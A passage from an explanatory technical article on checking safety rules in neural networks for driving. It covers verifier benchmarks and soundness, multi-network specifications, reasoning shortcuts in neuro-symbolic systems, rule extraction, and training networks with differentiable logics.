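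Developers can make verification easier by training networks for it. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave alpha-beta-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, using nearly 35 days of computing time. The table shows four of the six classifiers. "Certified" is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that changing the pixels by up to ε doesn't alter the result.

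| Classifier and allowed change ε | Correct on test images | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the standard network seems more robust than the wide one, but the timeouts make the comparison inconclusive. If the rule held in every check that timed out, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Counting timeouts as failures would favour the network that is easier to verify, which may not be the one that obeys the rule more often.

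For the larger ε, the developers also gave up over a quarter of the accuracy to get proofs for about a third of the images, which would be a bad trade for a car. That ε, 8/255, is 8 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a change people barely notice.

### How far to trust the word "proved"

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but trusting a claimed proof means trusting the verifier that produced it. A 2025 benchmark called SoundnessBench tested verifiers on 50 checks, each with a hidden counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT and CORA wrongly reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the checks, respectively. The alpha-beta-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so that tool's perfect result is weaker evidence than the errors found in the other two.

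On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 checks, but alpha-beta-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must conflict with a counterexample. Some of NNV's methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox, another competitor, reports that a rule holds when its samples suggest it does. An auditor has to know which method a tool used before repeating its verdict, and running a second verifier on the same queries seems well worth the computing time. A better solution would be to require tools to output proofs that can be checked, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would matter even more for tools like vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

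Many verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but the computer in a car rounds at every step, and Cordeiro and colleagues warn that the two versions can give different results. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a rule on some hardware but not on others. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. An auditor can avoid most such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter rule, for example that go(x) stays below 0.49 if the cut-off is 0.5.

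### Rules about things in pictures

The regions so far have been boxes of pixel values around known images. Describing a region by what the image shows can cover more varied scenes. In a competition benchmark called cGAN, a generator network produces an image of the road with a vehicle ahead, based on the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this in nine of the 21 checks and found counterexamples in the other 12. Such a proof covers only scenes that the generator can produce, and if the generator places a vehicle at the wrong distance, the error may be in the image rather than the estimate.

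The proposal by Xie and colleagues to use a second network as the definition of "stop sign" puts the extra network into the rule instead. Their specification language, NESAL, has a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the outputs. For the stop-sign rule, the input condition is that the driving network f and the sign detector g receive the same image. The verifier encodes both networks neuron by neuron and searches for an image x such that

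g(x) = "yes" and f(x) ≠ "decelerate"

The solver handles this as a larger set of conditions and treats the network being audited like any other. Xie and colleagues built a working prototype by extending Marabou to accept several networks in one query. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, released in 2026, removes the old limit of one network per query. Another tool, PyRAT, already supports such multi-network queries.

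The experiments used handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign. The networks were tiny, with at most 105 hidden neurons each, and the traffic-sign images measured only 16 by 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 checks, with up to half an hour for each, on three rules:

- If g detects a certain class, f must output that class.
- If an input resembles the training data and f assigns it to a certain class, f must do so with high confidence.
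- Two networks trained for the same task must give nearly the same outputs.

For the digits, the prototype found counterexamples in every check except one, which timed out. For the traffic signs, it proved the first rule in all cases and found counterexamples to the other two. The many failures are unsurprising because nobody had trained the networks to obey the rules.

The successful proofs are harder to interpret. They cover every possible input, including random noise, where there is no obvious reason for two separately trained networks to agree. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the images explains the result. Another possibility is that some of the detectors, which had only 15 hidden neurons, never return "yes", in which case the rule would hold automatically. One more query could check whether any input makes g return "yes".

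For the second rule, Xie and colleagues defined "resembles the training data" using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which tends to do so badly for unfamiliar inputs. The rule applies only to images that the autoencoder reproduces with an error of at most ε. Counterexamples found without this condition looked like random noise, while the examples selected with it looked much more like digits, so a developer could learn something from them. The autoencoder can also err, and a proof does not cover real images that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

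### When the defining network misses a sign

Suppose a verifier has proved the stop-sign rule for every possible image. The consequences for the car depend on whether g is right.

| Stop sign in view | g returns | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The car decelerates |
| yes | no | Nothing |
| no | yes | The car decelerates without a reason |
| no | no | Nothing |

The driving network f can therefore fail to slow down for a sign only if g misses that sign. If g misses 2% of signs, f fails on at most 2%, so the auditor only has to measure how often g misses signs. This can be measured only on a sample, so the limit on f's failure rate is a statistical estimate, even though the proof covers infinitely many images. If g misses 60 of 3,000 signs in independent, labelled frames, its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5% at 95% confidence, and so could the rate at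 which the car drives past stop signs.

The remaining failures are all in frames where g returns "no", so the auditor needs human labels or another detector to find them. Lowering the cut-off at which g returns "yes" reduces missed signs, but f then has to slow down for more objects that are not signs, which makes the rule harder to prove and the car worse to drive. g may also respond to something other than the sign, such as the white line on the road, a problem similar to the reasoning shortcuts described earlier.

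If a person has confirmed that a frame shows a stop sign, the auditor can use the verifier to check whether f returns "decelerate" for every image within a small distance ε of that frame, without the second network, g. Including g could only weaken the check, because if g fails to detect the sign throughout the region, the rule holds whatever the car does. g is useful for images that nobody has labelled, but proving the rule for all of them is feasible only for very small networks. I expect this restriction on network size to limit the method more than any shortage of good detectors.

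### Verifying a probability

For a probabilistic neuro-symbolic system, the auditor may want to prove that the probability of a rule stays above a limit throughout a region. Manginas and colleagues combined the networks and the compiled rule into a single graph. The rule's part of the graph consists only of additions and multiplications, so the auditor can propagate bounds through it as through a network layer.

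Take their braking rule again, with r, c and b for the probabilities of a red light, a car in front and braking. When braking and accelerating are the two outcomes of a single choice, the rule holds with probability

b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c)

Suppose the bounds for a region of images are 0.5 to 0.7 for r, 0.7 to 0.9 for c and 0.49 to 0.9 for b. A simple verifier takes the lowest value of each part separately. It uses 0.49 for the first b and 0.1 for (1 − b), which assumes b is 0.9. The resulting bound is 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.493, below the required 0.5, so the proof fails. But b cannot be 0.49 and 0.9 at once. With the same b in both places, the minimum is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.505, and the proof succeeds. As in the worked example, the first bound was loose because it treated two occurrences of the same quantity as independent.

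Even the successful proof does not show that the car obeys the rule. At the lowest point, the networks return 0.7 for a red light, 0.9 for a car in front and 0.51 for accelerating. If the car takes the more likely action, it accelerates towards a red light and another car, even though the probability that it obeys the rule is 0.505. To rule this out, the auditor has to verify the decision itself, by proving that b stays above 0.5 on every image in the region.

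## Testing whether the learned symbols mean what the rules say

A proof about the network's value for "pedestrian" protects people only if that value rises when a pedestrian is in view, and training may not have ensured that. Developers usually have many recordings of what drivers did, but few frames with every pedestrian and traffic light labeled. They therefore often train the whole system on the drivers' decisions alone, so nothing in the training data specifies what "pedestrian" should respond to.

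### Why correct decisions do not determine the concepts

In Marconato and colleagues' model of the training data, every image x shows some combination of true concepts, t(x), such as "pedestrian, no red light". The rules turn this combination into the correct decision y = β(t(x)), here "stop". Developers have x and y but not t(x). The system they train consists of a concept extractor f and an inference layer that applies the same rules β, so its decision is β(f(x)). Training adjusts f until β(f(x)) matches y. If they match even though f extracts the wrong concepts, the system has learned a reasoning shortcut.

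A short proof shows that more data cannot rule this out. Take two different combinations of concepts, c and c′, that lead to the same decision, so β(c) = β(c′), and suppose that some images show c. Let f return c′ for those images and the true concepts for all others. Then

β(f(x)) = β(t(x)) = y for every image x

so f fits the data perfectly, although it differs from t. The equation holds for every possible image, so collecting more of them changes nothing. The proof only assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent f.

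If the rules map every combination of concepts to a different decision, a system with perfect decisions must have the right concepts, because β(f(x)) = β(t(x)) then implies f(x) = t(x). Traffic rules rarely work like this because a car has few actions and a street has many possible situations. In BDD-OIA, the 21 yes/no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, while the four actions have at most 16.

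### Counting the readings that fit

For a small rule set, an auditor can count how many ways of assigning concepts to situations would give perfect decisions. The two-way driving rule has two concepts and therefore four situations.

| In view | Correct decision | What the network could report and still be right | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | 1 |
| Red light only | stop | red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
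| Pedestrian only | stop | red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
| Both | stop | red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 27 readings, 26 of which are wrong. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in general, M combinations that lead to the same decision contribute a factor of Mᴹ. If we add a third concept, "green light", and the car may go only on green with no pedestrian and no red light, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 readings.

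These counts apply when the training data includes every situation. If no frame shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network could report anything for that situation, and the number of readings rises from 27 to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

Handwritten digits make another simple test case. Suppose the network processes each digit separately and the training data contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read the 4 and the 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives 10 options. It can read the 3 and the 2 as any two digits that add up to 5, which gives 6 options. Of the 60 combinations, one is correct and the other 59 are shortcuts. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5 and therefore the 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then determines the 3 and the 2, so these two examples eliminate all 59 shortcuts.

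### What a shortcut damages

A shortcut does not worsen the car's decisions on traffic like that in the training data, and the inference layer still applies the rules. Marconato and colleagues say that such a system is usable if people need only accurate decisions that obey the rules. The shortcut does harm when someone relies on the concepts themselves.

In their main example, engineers take the concept extractor from an ordinary car and use it in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If the extractor reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives towards them. It is safe only if the extractor reports a pedestrian in both of the situations that include one. Of the 27 readings, 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 meet this condition. The other 15 endanger someone, although all 27 worked perfectly in the car.

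The explanations also become unreliable. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log may record "red light" as the reason, and an investigator who uses the log to diagnose a later accident would look for the wrong fault.

The most serious problem for an audit is that errors in the network's concepts carry over into the rule check. Suppose an auditor uses the network's own outputs to test the rule "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops". If the network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, the auditor is testing how the car behaves at red lights. If it reports every pedestrian as a red light, the rule's condition never holds, so the score is perfect. A rule that takes its concept from a second network, as in NESAL, has the same weakness.

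### Do networks learn shortcuts in practice?

The count shows only that shortcuts are possible. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained several systems on MNIST-Half, a task with the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of assigning values to the digits satisfy all four sums.

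| Image shows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Another shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

NeurASP and Takemura and Inoue's own method both averaged 41.1% accuracy in identifying the digits over ten runs. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the standard test images for these five digits. The systems therefore seem to have recognised those two digits and misread the other three, probably in every run, which is the pattern both shortcuts produce.

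Some systems apparently scored low because they failed to learn the task at all, not because they learned a shortcut. Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss reached 19.1%, the share of zeros in the test images, so they may have returned 0 for every image, which would get three of the four sums wrong. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, but any reading of the digits that fits the sums gets the zeros and ones right, so it apparently didn't fit the sums. An auditor would notice these failures from the wrong sums.

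Takemura and Inoue then added the sum 0 + 2 = 2, which leaves only the correct reading. NeurASP rose to 97.4% when its rules listed every valid pair of digits, but stayed at 41.1% when the same rules used the compact form N = N1 + N2. Takemura and Inoue's method reached 68.3%, and 99.5% after two more sums. Logic Tensor Networks did not improve. A count of one guarantees correct concepts only for a network that fits the data perfectly, and training may not produce one. The auditor therefore has to measure the concepts even when the count is one.

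### Diagnosing shortcuts before and after training

The auditor can start by counting the mappings the rules permit, before anyone trains a network. Counting by hand soon becomes impractical. With two yes/no concepts, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from the true combinations of values to the combinations the network reports, and with three there are 8⁸, or about 17 million. The benchmark suite rsbench includes a tool, countrss, that encodes the permitted mappings as a logical formula and estimates the formula's number of solutions, within a stated margin of error and with a stated probability.

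To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that each reported concept depends on a single true one. This leaves only two of the 27 readings for the driving rule, the correct one and the swap. A reading such as "report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light" depends on both true concepts, so the tool would not count it. Before relying on a low count, an auditor should check whether the network's design keeps the concepts separate.

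A solver can also check whether any unintended meaning of the symbols fits the rules. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) write each rule as a constraint on what the network's outputs stand for, exclude the intended meaning and use the solver to search for another. If it finds none, the rules determine the concepts. In the worst case, this check is as hard as proving that a propositional formula has no solution. But on eight tasks from rsbench, the search, limited to 10,000 solutions, took about half a second or less. The table shows four of the tasks.

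| Task | Outputs | Wrong readings | Wrong readings if each output must have its own concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums (MNIST-Half) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Coloured shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

For the shapes and the driving task, the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples. The full training data might rule out many of these readings. They also tried to repair the rule sets by specifying the meaning of one output at a time. BDD-OIA needed an addition for each of its 21 outputs, so the repair in effect meant defining every concept by hand.

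Takemura and colleagues show with the digits 0, 1 and 2 that checking for swaps alone is not enough. The rules require each digit to be one more than the previous one, except that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but shifting all three to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 does not.

If several readings remain, a few well-chosen labels may be enough to identify the correct one. In another of their examples, the network has to assign the digits 0 to 3 to four kinds of image, using each digit once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight readings satisfy these rules. Asking a person what the first image shows leaves two, and asking about the second leaves one. With k wrong readings and r possible answers to each question, the auditor needs at least log(k + 1)/log r questions, rounded up. Here k is 7 and r is 4, so the minimum is two. In the worst case, the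 auditor has to ask about every output on which the readings disagree.

After training, the auditor compares the concepts each network reports with human labels. In an example with 1,000 labelled frames, 600 show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 250 show only a red light, 100 show only a pedestrian and 50 show both. All three networks in the table make the right decision on every frame.

| Network | "Pedestrian" correct | Pedestrians detected | Collapse |
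|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts | 100% | 150 of 150 | 0 |
| Swaps the two concepts | 65% | 50 of 150 | 0 |
| Reports every pedestrian as a red light | 85% | 0 of 150 | 0.5 |

Accuracy alone is misleading. The network that never reports a pedestrian scores 85% because most frames don't contain one, while the swapped network scores lower but detects a third of the pedestrians. Collapse, a measure from rsbench, is the share of possible combinations that a network never reports. It can be used to detect that the first network merges situations, but not that the second swaps its symbols. The auditor should also report how many pedestrians the network detects, and should include enough frames that show a pedestrian without a red light, because frames with both or neither cannot reveal a swap.

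A swap is also the easiest error to repair, because engineers can exchange the two names. Renaming works only if the network distinguishes the three "stop" situations. Of the 27 readings, 6 distinguish all three, and the other 21 merge at least two.

### Remedies and how well they work

Training one extractor on several tasks excludes readings that fit only some of them. If the driving data includes emergencies under the ambulance rule, the network must also distinguish a lone red light from the situations with a pedestrian. This reduces the 27 readings to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, provided the system is told when there is an emergency. The network can then be wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present.

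The number of possible readings depends on which tasks developers choose. In the example with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, they could add a label for whether the first digit is larger than the second, which reduces the 60 readings to 15. They could instead add the product. Marconato and colleagues state that sums and products together leave only the correct reading, but four remain in this example because swapping 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Using all three labels leaves only the correct reading.

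Adding a more specific rule, such as "a light is never red and green at once", can help the network tell pedestrians from red lights. If a frame contains a green light and a pedestrian, a network that reports the pedestrian as a red light now breaks that rule. This works only if the training data contains such frames and the network detects green lights correctly. It doesn't work for digit sums, because adding a rule to arithmetic would change the task.

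People can label the concepts directly, but a flexible network may learn the labelled combinations and still misread the rest. *Right for the Right Reasons* compares partial labels with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, a task with sums of selected digit pairs. It reports F1 scores for the digits, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed and false detections.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
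|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Also train the system to reconstruct the image | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reward the use of all digits (entropy) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Label every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and the labels for 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction penalises a network for merging two digits, because the network can't redraw both a 4 and a 5 from the same symbol. It doesn't penalise swapping them, since the network can learn to draw a 5 whenever the symbol is "4". The entropy reward doesn't penalise swaps either, because it encourages the network to use every symbol whether or not the symbols match the images.

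**Prototypes.** The method in the last row of the table uses a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The prototype for a digit is the average embedding of that digit's labelled examples, and a new image gets the digit whose prototype is nearest. If an image's squared distance is 1 to the prototype for 4 and 3 to the prototype for 5, and the other prototypes are far away, the probability of a 4 is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88. Every training step therefore uses both the rules and the images' resemblance to the labelled examples. The method assumes that images of one concept form a cluster, which is plausible for digits.

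The results with prototypes are far less convincing for street scenes. On BDD-OIA, with 126 labelled frames, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each case. Collapse fell clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used many more combinations of concepts, but mostly the wrong ones. Missing examples also lowered the score in a task with coloured shapes, from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none. According to Marconato and colleagues, none of the four kinds of remedy tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, removed all its shortcuts.

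**Ensembles that reveal uncertainty.** If the shortcuts remain, the system can still warn people which concepts to distrust. BEARS trains several extractors and rewards them for disagreeing about concepts while making the right decisions. Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian, and one extractor outputs "pedestrian" while another outputs "red light". Averaging their outputs gives 0.5 for each of these concepts, which signals a problem. Neither extractor outputs "green light", so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about that concept. Ensembles of 5 to 10 extractors were enough in practice, and building them requires no concept labels. People can then label the most uncertain concepts first.

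The system has to average whole combinations of concepts. If it treated the two averages of 0.5 as independent, it would calculate a 25% chance that neither a pedestrian nor a red light is present and give "go" that probability, even though both extractors would stop. Agreement among an ensemble's extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

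### Networks that satisfy a rule trivially

A network can also satisfy a rule trivially by making its condition false. Li and colleagues found this with unlabelled sixes and the rule about upside-down nines, and Takemura and Inoue repeated this kind of test with eight systems. For images of sixes, they measured how often each system recognised the six and how often it avoided the answer "9" for the rotated image, which satisfies the rule automatically. The table shows results for six of the eight systems.

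| System | Rotated six not classified as 9 | Six recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 100% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0% | 87.6% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 96.9% | 0% | 83.5% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

The network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule on every six but classified none of them correctly. The result for Li and colleagues' method is surprising because they designed it to prevent this failure and it worked in their own test. The difference may come from the training set-up, and it suggests that developers should not assume a published remedy will work in their system.

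Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to a direct link between each network output and one logical symbol, but they acknowledge that the link alone is not enough. NeurASP has such a link and recognised no sixes, while DeepStochLog, which has no such link, did best. Takemura and Inoue's method was less reliable on other data. It recognised 65.6% of nines when the nines lacked labels, and 42.4% of sixes in another collection of handwritten digits.

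Unlike a reasoning shortcut, trivial satisfaction usually produces wrong answers, here on the missing digit. The auditor has to check each digit's results separately, because an overall accuracy of 87.6% does not show that one digit is missing entirely.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

So far the rules have come from people. In rule extraction, researchers instead look for rules that describe what a trained network already does. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanations for deep networks, 79 of which extract rules or other symbolic knowledge after training.

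In a common method, the auditor runs the network on many inputs, records its decisions and fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, and each path through it is an if-then rule. For the driving network, the questions could use human labels, such as "is there a pedestrian?" and "is it dark?". The tree is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that people can read in place of the network.

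Fidelity measures how well the surrogate h imitates the network's decisions d on n test inputs:

fidelity = (number of inputs with h(x) = d(x)) / n

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares decisions with the correct answers. If the network makes a mistake, a faithful surrogate makes the same one. A larger tree usually has higher fidelity but is harder to read, so an auditor should report both its size and its fidelity.

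High fidelity doesn't prove that the network always follows the extracted rule. Suppose a network makes the right decision on all but 60 of 10,000 frames, and in those 60 it drives on even though a pedestrian is crossing in the dark. The extracted rule "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light" has a fidelity of 99.4%, but it misses the failure an auditor most needs to find. Its fidelity on frames with pedestrians in the dark could be zero. The auditor should measure fidelity separately for conditions like this one and examine every frame on which the rule and the network disagree.

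Even if the surrogate matches the network on all 3,000 independent frames, the two could still disagree on up to 0.1% of similar traffic, at 95% confidence. A verifier could try to prove that they agree throughout a region, but only if the network is small enough for such proofs. Stan and colleagues also warn of "surrogate drift". If engineers retrain the network, for example, the old rules may no longer describe it.

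Rule extraction can't detect a reasoning shortcut from decisions either. All 27 readings of the driving rule produce the same decisions, so each leads to the same extracted rule with perfect fidelity. To find the shortcut, the auditor must also extract rules for the concept outputs. If the best description of the network's "red light" output is "there is a pedestrian or a red light", the auditor can confirm the error by running the network on a few frames that show a pedestrian and no light.

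## Retraining a network on the rules it failed

When a verifier finds an image of a pedestrian for which the driving network keeps going, engineers can add that image to the training data with the correct answer. This corrects the network's output for that image, but the next search may well find a similar image that it gets wrong. **Property-driven training** adds the rule to the loss, so that each training step reduces violations as well as wrong predictions.

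### Adding the rule to the loss

Ordinary training minimises a prediction loss L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Property-driven training adds a rule loss R, which a differentiable logic produces from the specification. For examples x with correct answers y, training then minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + λ · max R(f(x′), y)

where the maximum covers every input x′ within ε of x. The number λ sets how much the rule counts.

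Suppose a training frame shows a pedestrian and the network returns 0.4 for go, which satisfies the rule that go must not exceed 0.5. A search of the images within ε of that frame finds one where go is 0.7. With DL2, the rule loss is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and training adjusts the weights to lower go on that image. The search has to start again at every training step because the worst image changes with the weights.

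Finding the true maximum would amount to verifying the network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. This method calculates how the rule loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has left the region to the boundary. After about 20 steps, training treats the result as the worst image. For a rule about sensor readings, the search can cover the whole box of readings that the rule's condition describes, as Flinkow and colleagues showed in 2025 with a drone controller.

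### One specification for training and proof

After training, engineers run a verifier and, if it finds counterexamples, train the network again. This loop makes sense only if training and verification use the same rule. By default, people write the rule separately for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and trust their own judgement that the three versions agree.

Vehicle, the tool that Daggitt and colleagues built to close the embedding gap, generates all three versions from one specification. For the car in the cross-wind, it turns the limits on the sensor readings into the region to search. It uses a logic that the engineer chooses, such as DL2, to turn the condition on the controller, |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, into a loss. If the expression between the bars equals 1.5 for some pair of readings, the loss is 0.25.

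Daggitt and colleagues proved that the loss and the verifier's queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". Training therefore pushes the network towards the rule that the verifier will check, but the network may still not satisfy it. They say that guaranteeing a network will obey its specification after training is an open problem.

Retraining also makes earlier proofs obsolete, because they apply to the old weights. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file with each result. If someone replaces the file, the larger proof that the car stays on the road no longer passes the proof assistant's check. An auditor could use the same method to confirm that the network in the car is the one the verifier examined.

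### What the gradient passes on

A rule influences training only through its gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when each part of the rule changes slightly. Suppose a frame scores 0.3 on one rule and 0.6 on another. Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic, uses the minimum for "and", so the combined score is 0.3. Raising the second score to 0.9 would not change the combined score, so training works only on the first rule. If both rules score 0.3, improving only one of them leaves the minimum at 0.3.

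In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) sought better rewards for robots that learn by trial and error. The tasks were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for measurements that change over time. When a task's score is the minimum of its parts' scores, a robot gets no extra reward for progress on any part except the lowest-scoring one, so it has no reason to keep improving the others. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. If every part holds, they replace the minimum with a weighted average in which the lowest score counts most. If some part fails, they use a second formula that keeps the total negative.

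Łukasiewicz logic computes "and" as max(a + b − 1, 0), which gives 0 for scores of 0.3 and 0.6 and still gives 0 after a small improvement in both. Training then receives no signal from either rule, although the frame does badly on one of them. The product formula gives 0.18 and responds to changes in either score, but only weakly when both are close to 0.

DL2 adds up the violations. Quantitative linear logic (QLL), whose theory Capucci and colleagues developed, has the smooth "and" described earlier, with its adjustable hardness p. For two losses a and b, the slope for a is

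e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb))

and the slopes for a and b always add up to 1. The table compares the slopes for two conditions, each with a limit that the network either exceeds or meets with some margin.

| State of the two conditions | Worst condition only | DL2 | QLL, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken by 0.3 and broken by 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Broken by 0.3 and met by 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
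| Met by 0.1 and met by 0.3 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

QLL gives most weight to the worse condition but still counts the other. In the last row, where the network meets both limits, the DL2 loss is 0 and flat, while the QLL loss still has a slope.

Each of these formulas has some drawback because, by the theorem of Varnai and Dimarogonas mentioned earlier, an "and" cannot be idempotent (repeating a statement changes nothing), associative (grouping doesn't matter) and responsive to every part all at once. If three statements score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.51, associativity lets us combine the two equal scores first, and idempotence reduces them to a single 0.5, which leaves "0.5 and 0.51". If the second score then rises to 0.51, combining the two equal scores again leaves "0.5 and 0.51". The total is the same although one statement has improved, so the formula does not respond to every part.

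None of these logics is idempotent, associative and responsive at once. The minimum is idempotent and associative but not responsive. Varnai and Dimarogonas's formula is not associative, so it has to take all the statements at once. DL2, the product and QLL are not idempotent, so listing a rule twice changes the loss, though for QLL the change is never more than (ln 2)/p. Affeldt and colleagues supplied missing steps in the published proofs of responsiveness and also found that the STL formula turns into the minimum as its hardness setting grows, and then loses its responsiveness too.

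### Attacks and proofs compared

In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues tested how well networks obey a rule after training with each logic. They used three collections of small images, each 28 by 28 pixels: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing and footwear (Fashion-MNIST), and 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. The main comparison covered four rules, each of which had to hold for every image within ε of a test image:

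- The score for the correct class stays above a fixed threshold.
- The correct class keeps the highest score.
- The correct class of a clothing item outscores every kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear.
- For each pair of opposite faces on a die, the network reports exactly one.

The third rule allows the network to mistake a shirt for a coat but not for a sandal.

Every network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), each experiment ran with five random seeds, and the settings were not tuned for individual logics. λ was chosen so that the rule's gradient was half as large as the gradient of the prediction loss. Compliance was measured in two ways. *Attacked satisfaction* is the share of test regions in which a search finds no counterexample. *Verified satisfaction* is the share in which a verifier, Marabou, proves that none exists. Marabou checked a random subset of the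 test images through Vehicle, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

The table gives average percentages. For each network, the first attack used the same logic as training and the second used QLL. STL and QLL have a hardness of 5.

| Rule | Logic used in training | Accuracy | Attacked, same logic | Attacked, QLL | Verified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: correct class highest (ε = 0.2) | None | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
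| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Dice: one of each opposite pair (ε = 4/255) | None | 83.8 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 84.4 | 92.2 | 27.0 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| Clothing and footwear (ε = 0.1) | None | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
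| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Digits: score above threshold (ε = 0.1) | None | 97.6 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | STL or QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |

The Gödel result for digits shows that an attack can make training look much more successful than it was. The attack found no counterexample in 94.7% of the regions, but Marabou proved the rule in none of them and timed out in only 0.4%, so it found counterexamples in the other 99.6%.

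The size of the gap for DL2 on clothing and footwear is less certain because Marabou timed out on 36.6% of the regions it examined. It proved that the rule held in 31.0% and found a counterexample in the remaining 32.4%. The true satisfaction rate in that sample is therefore between 31.0% and 67.6%, still far below the 99.8% measured with the attack.

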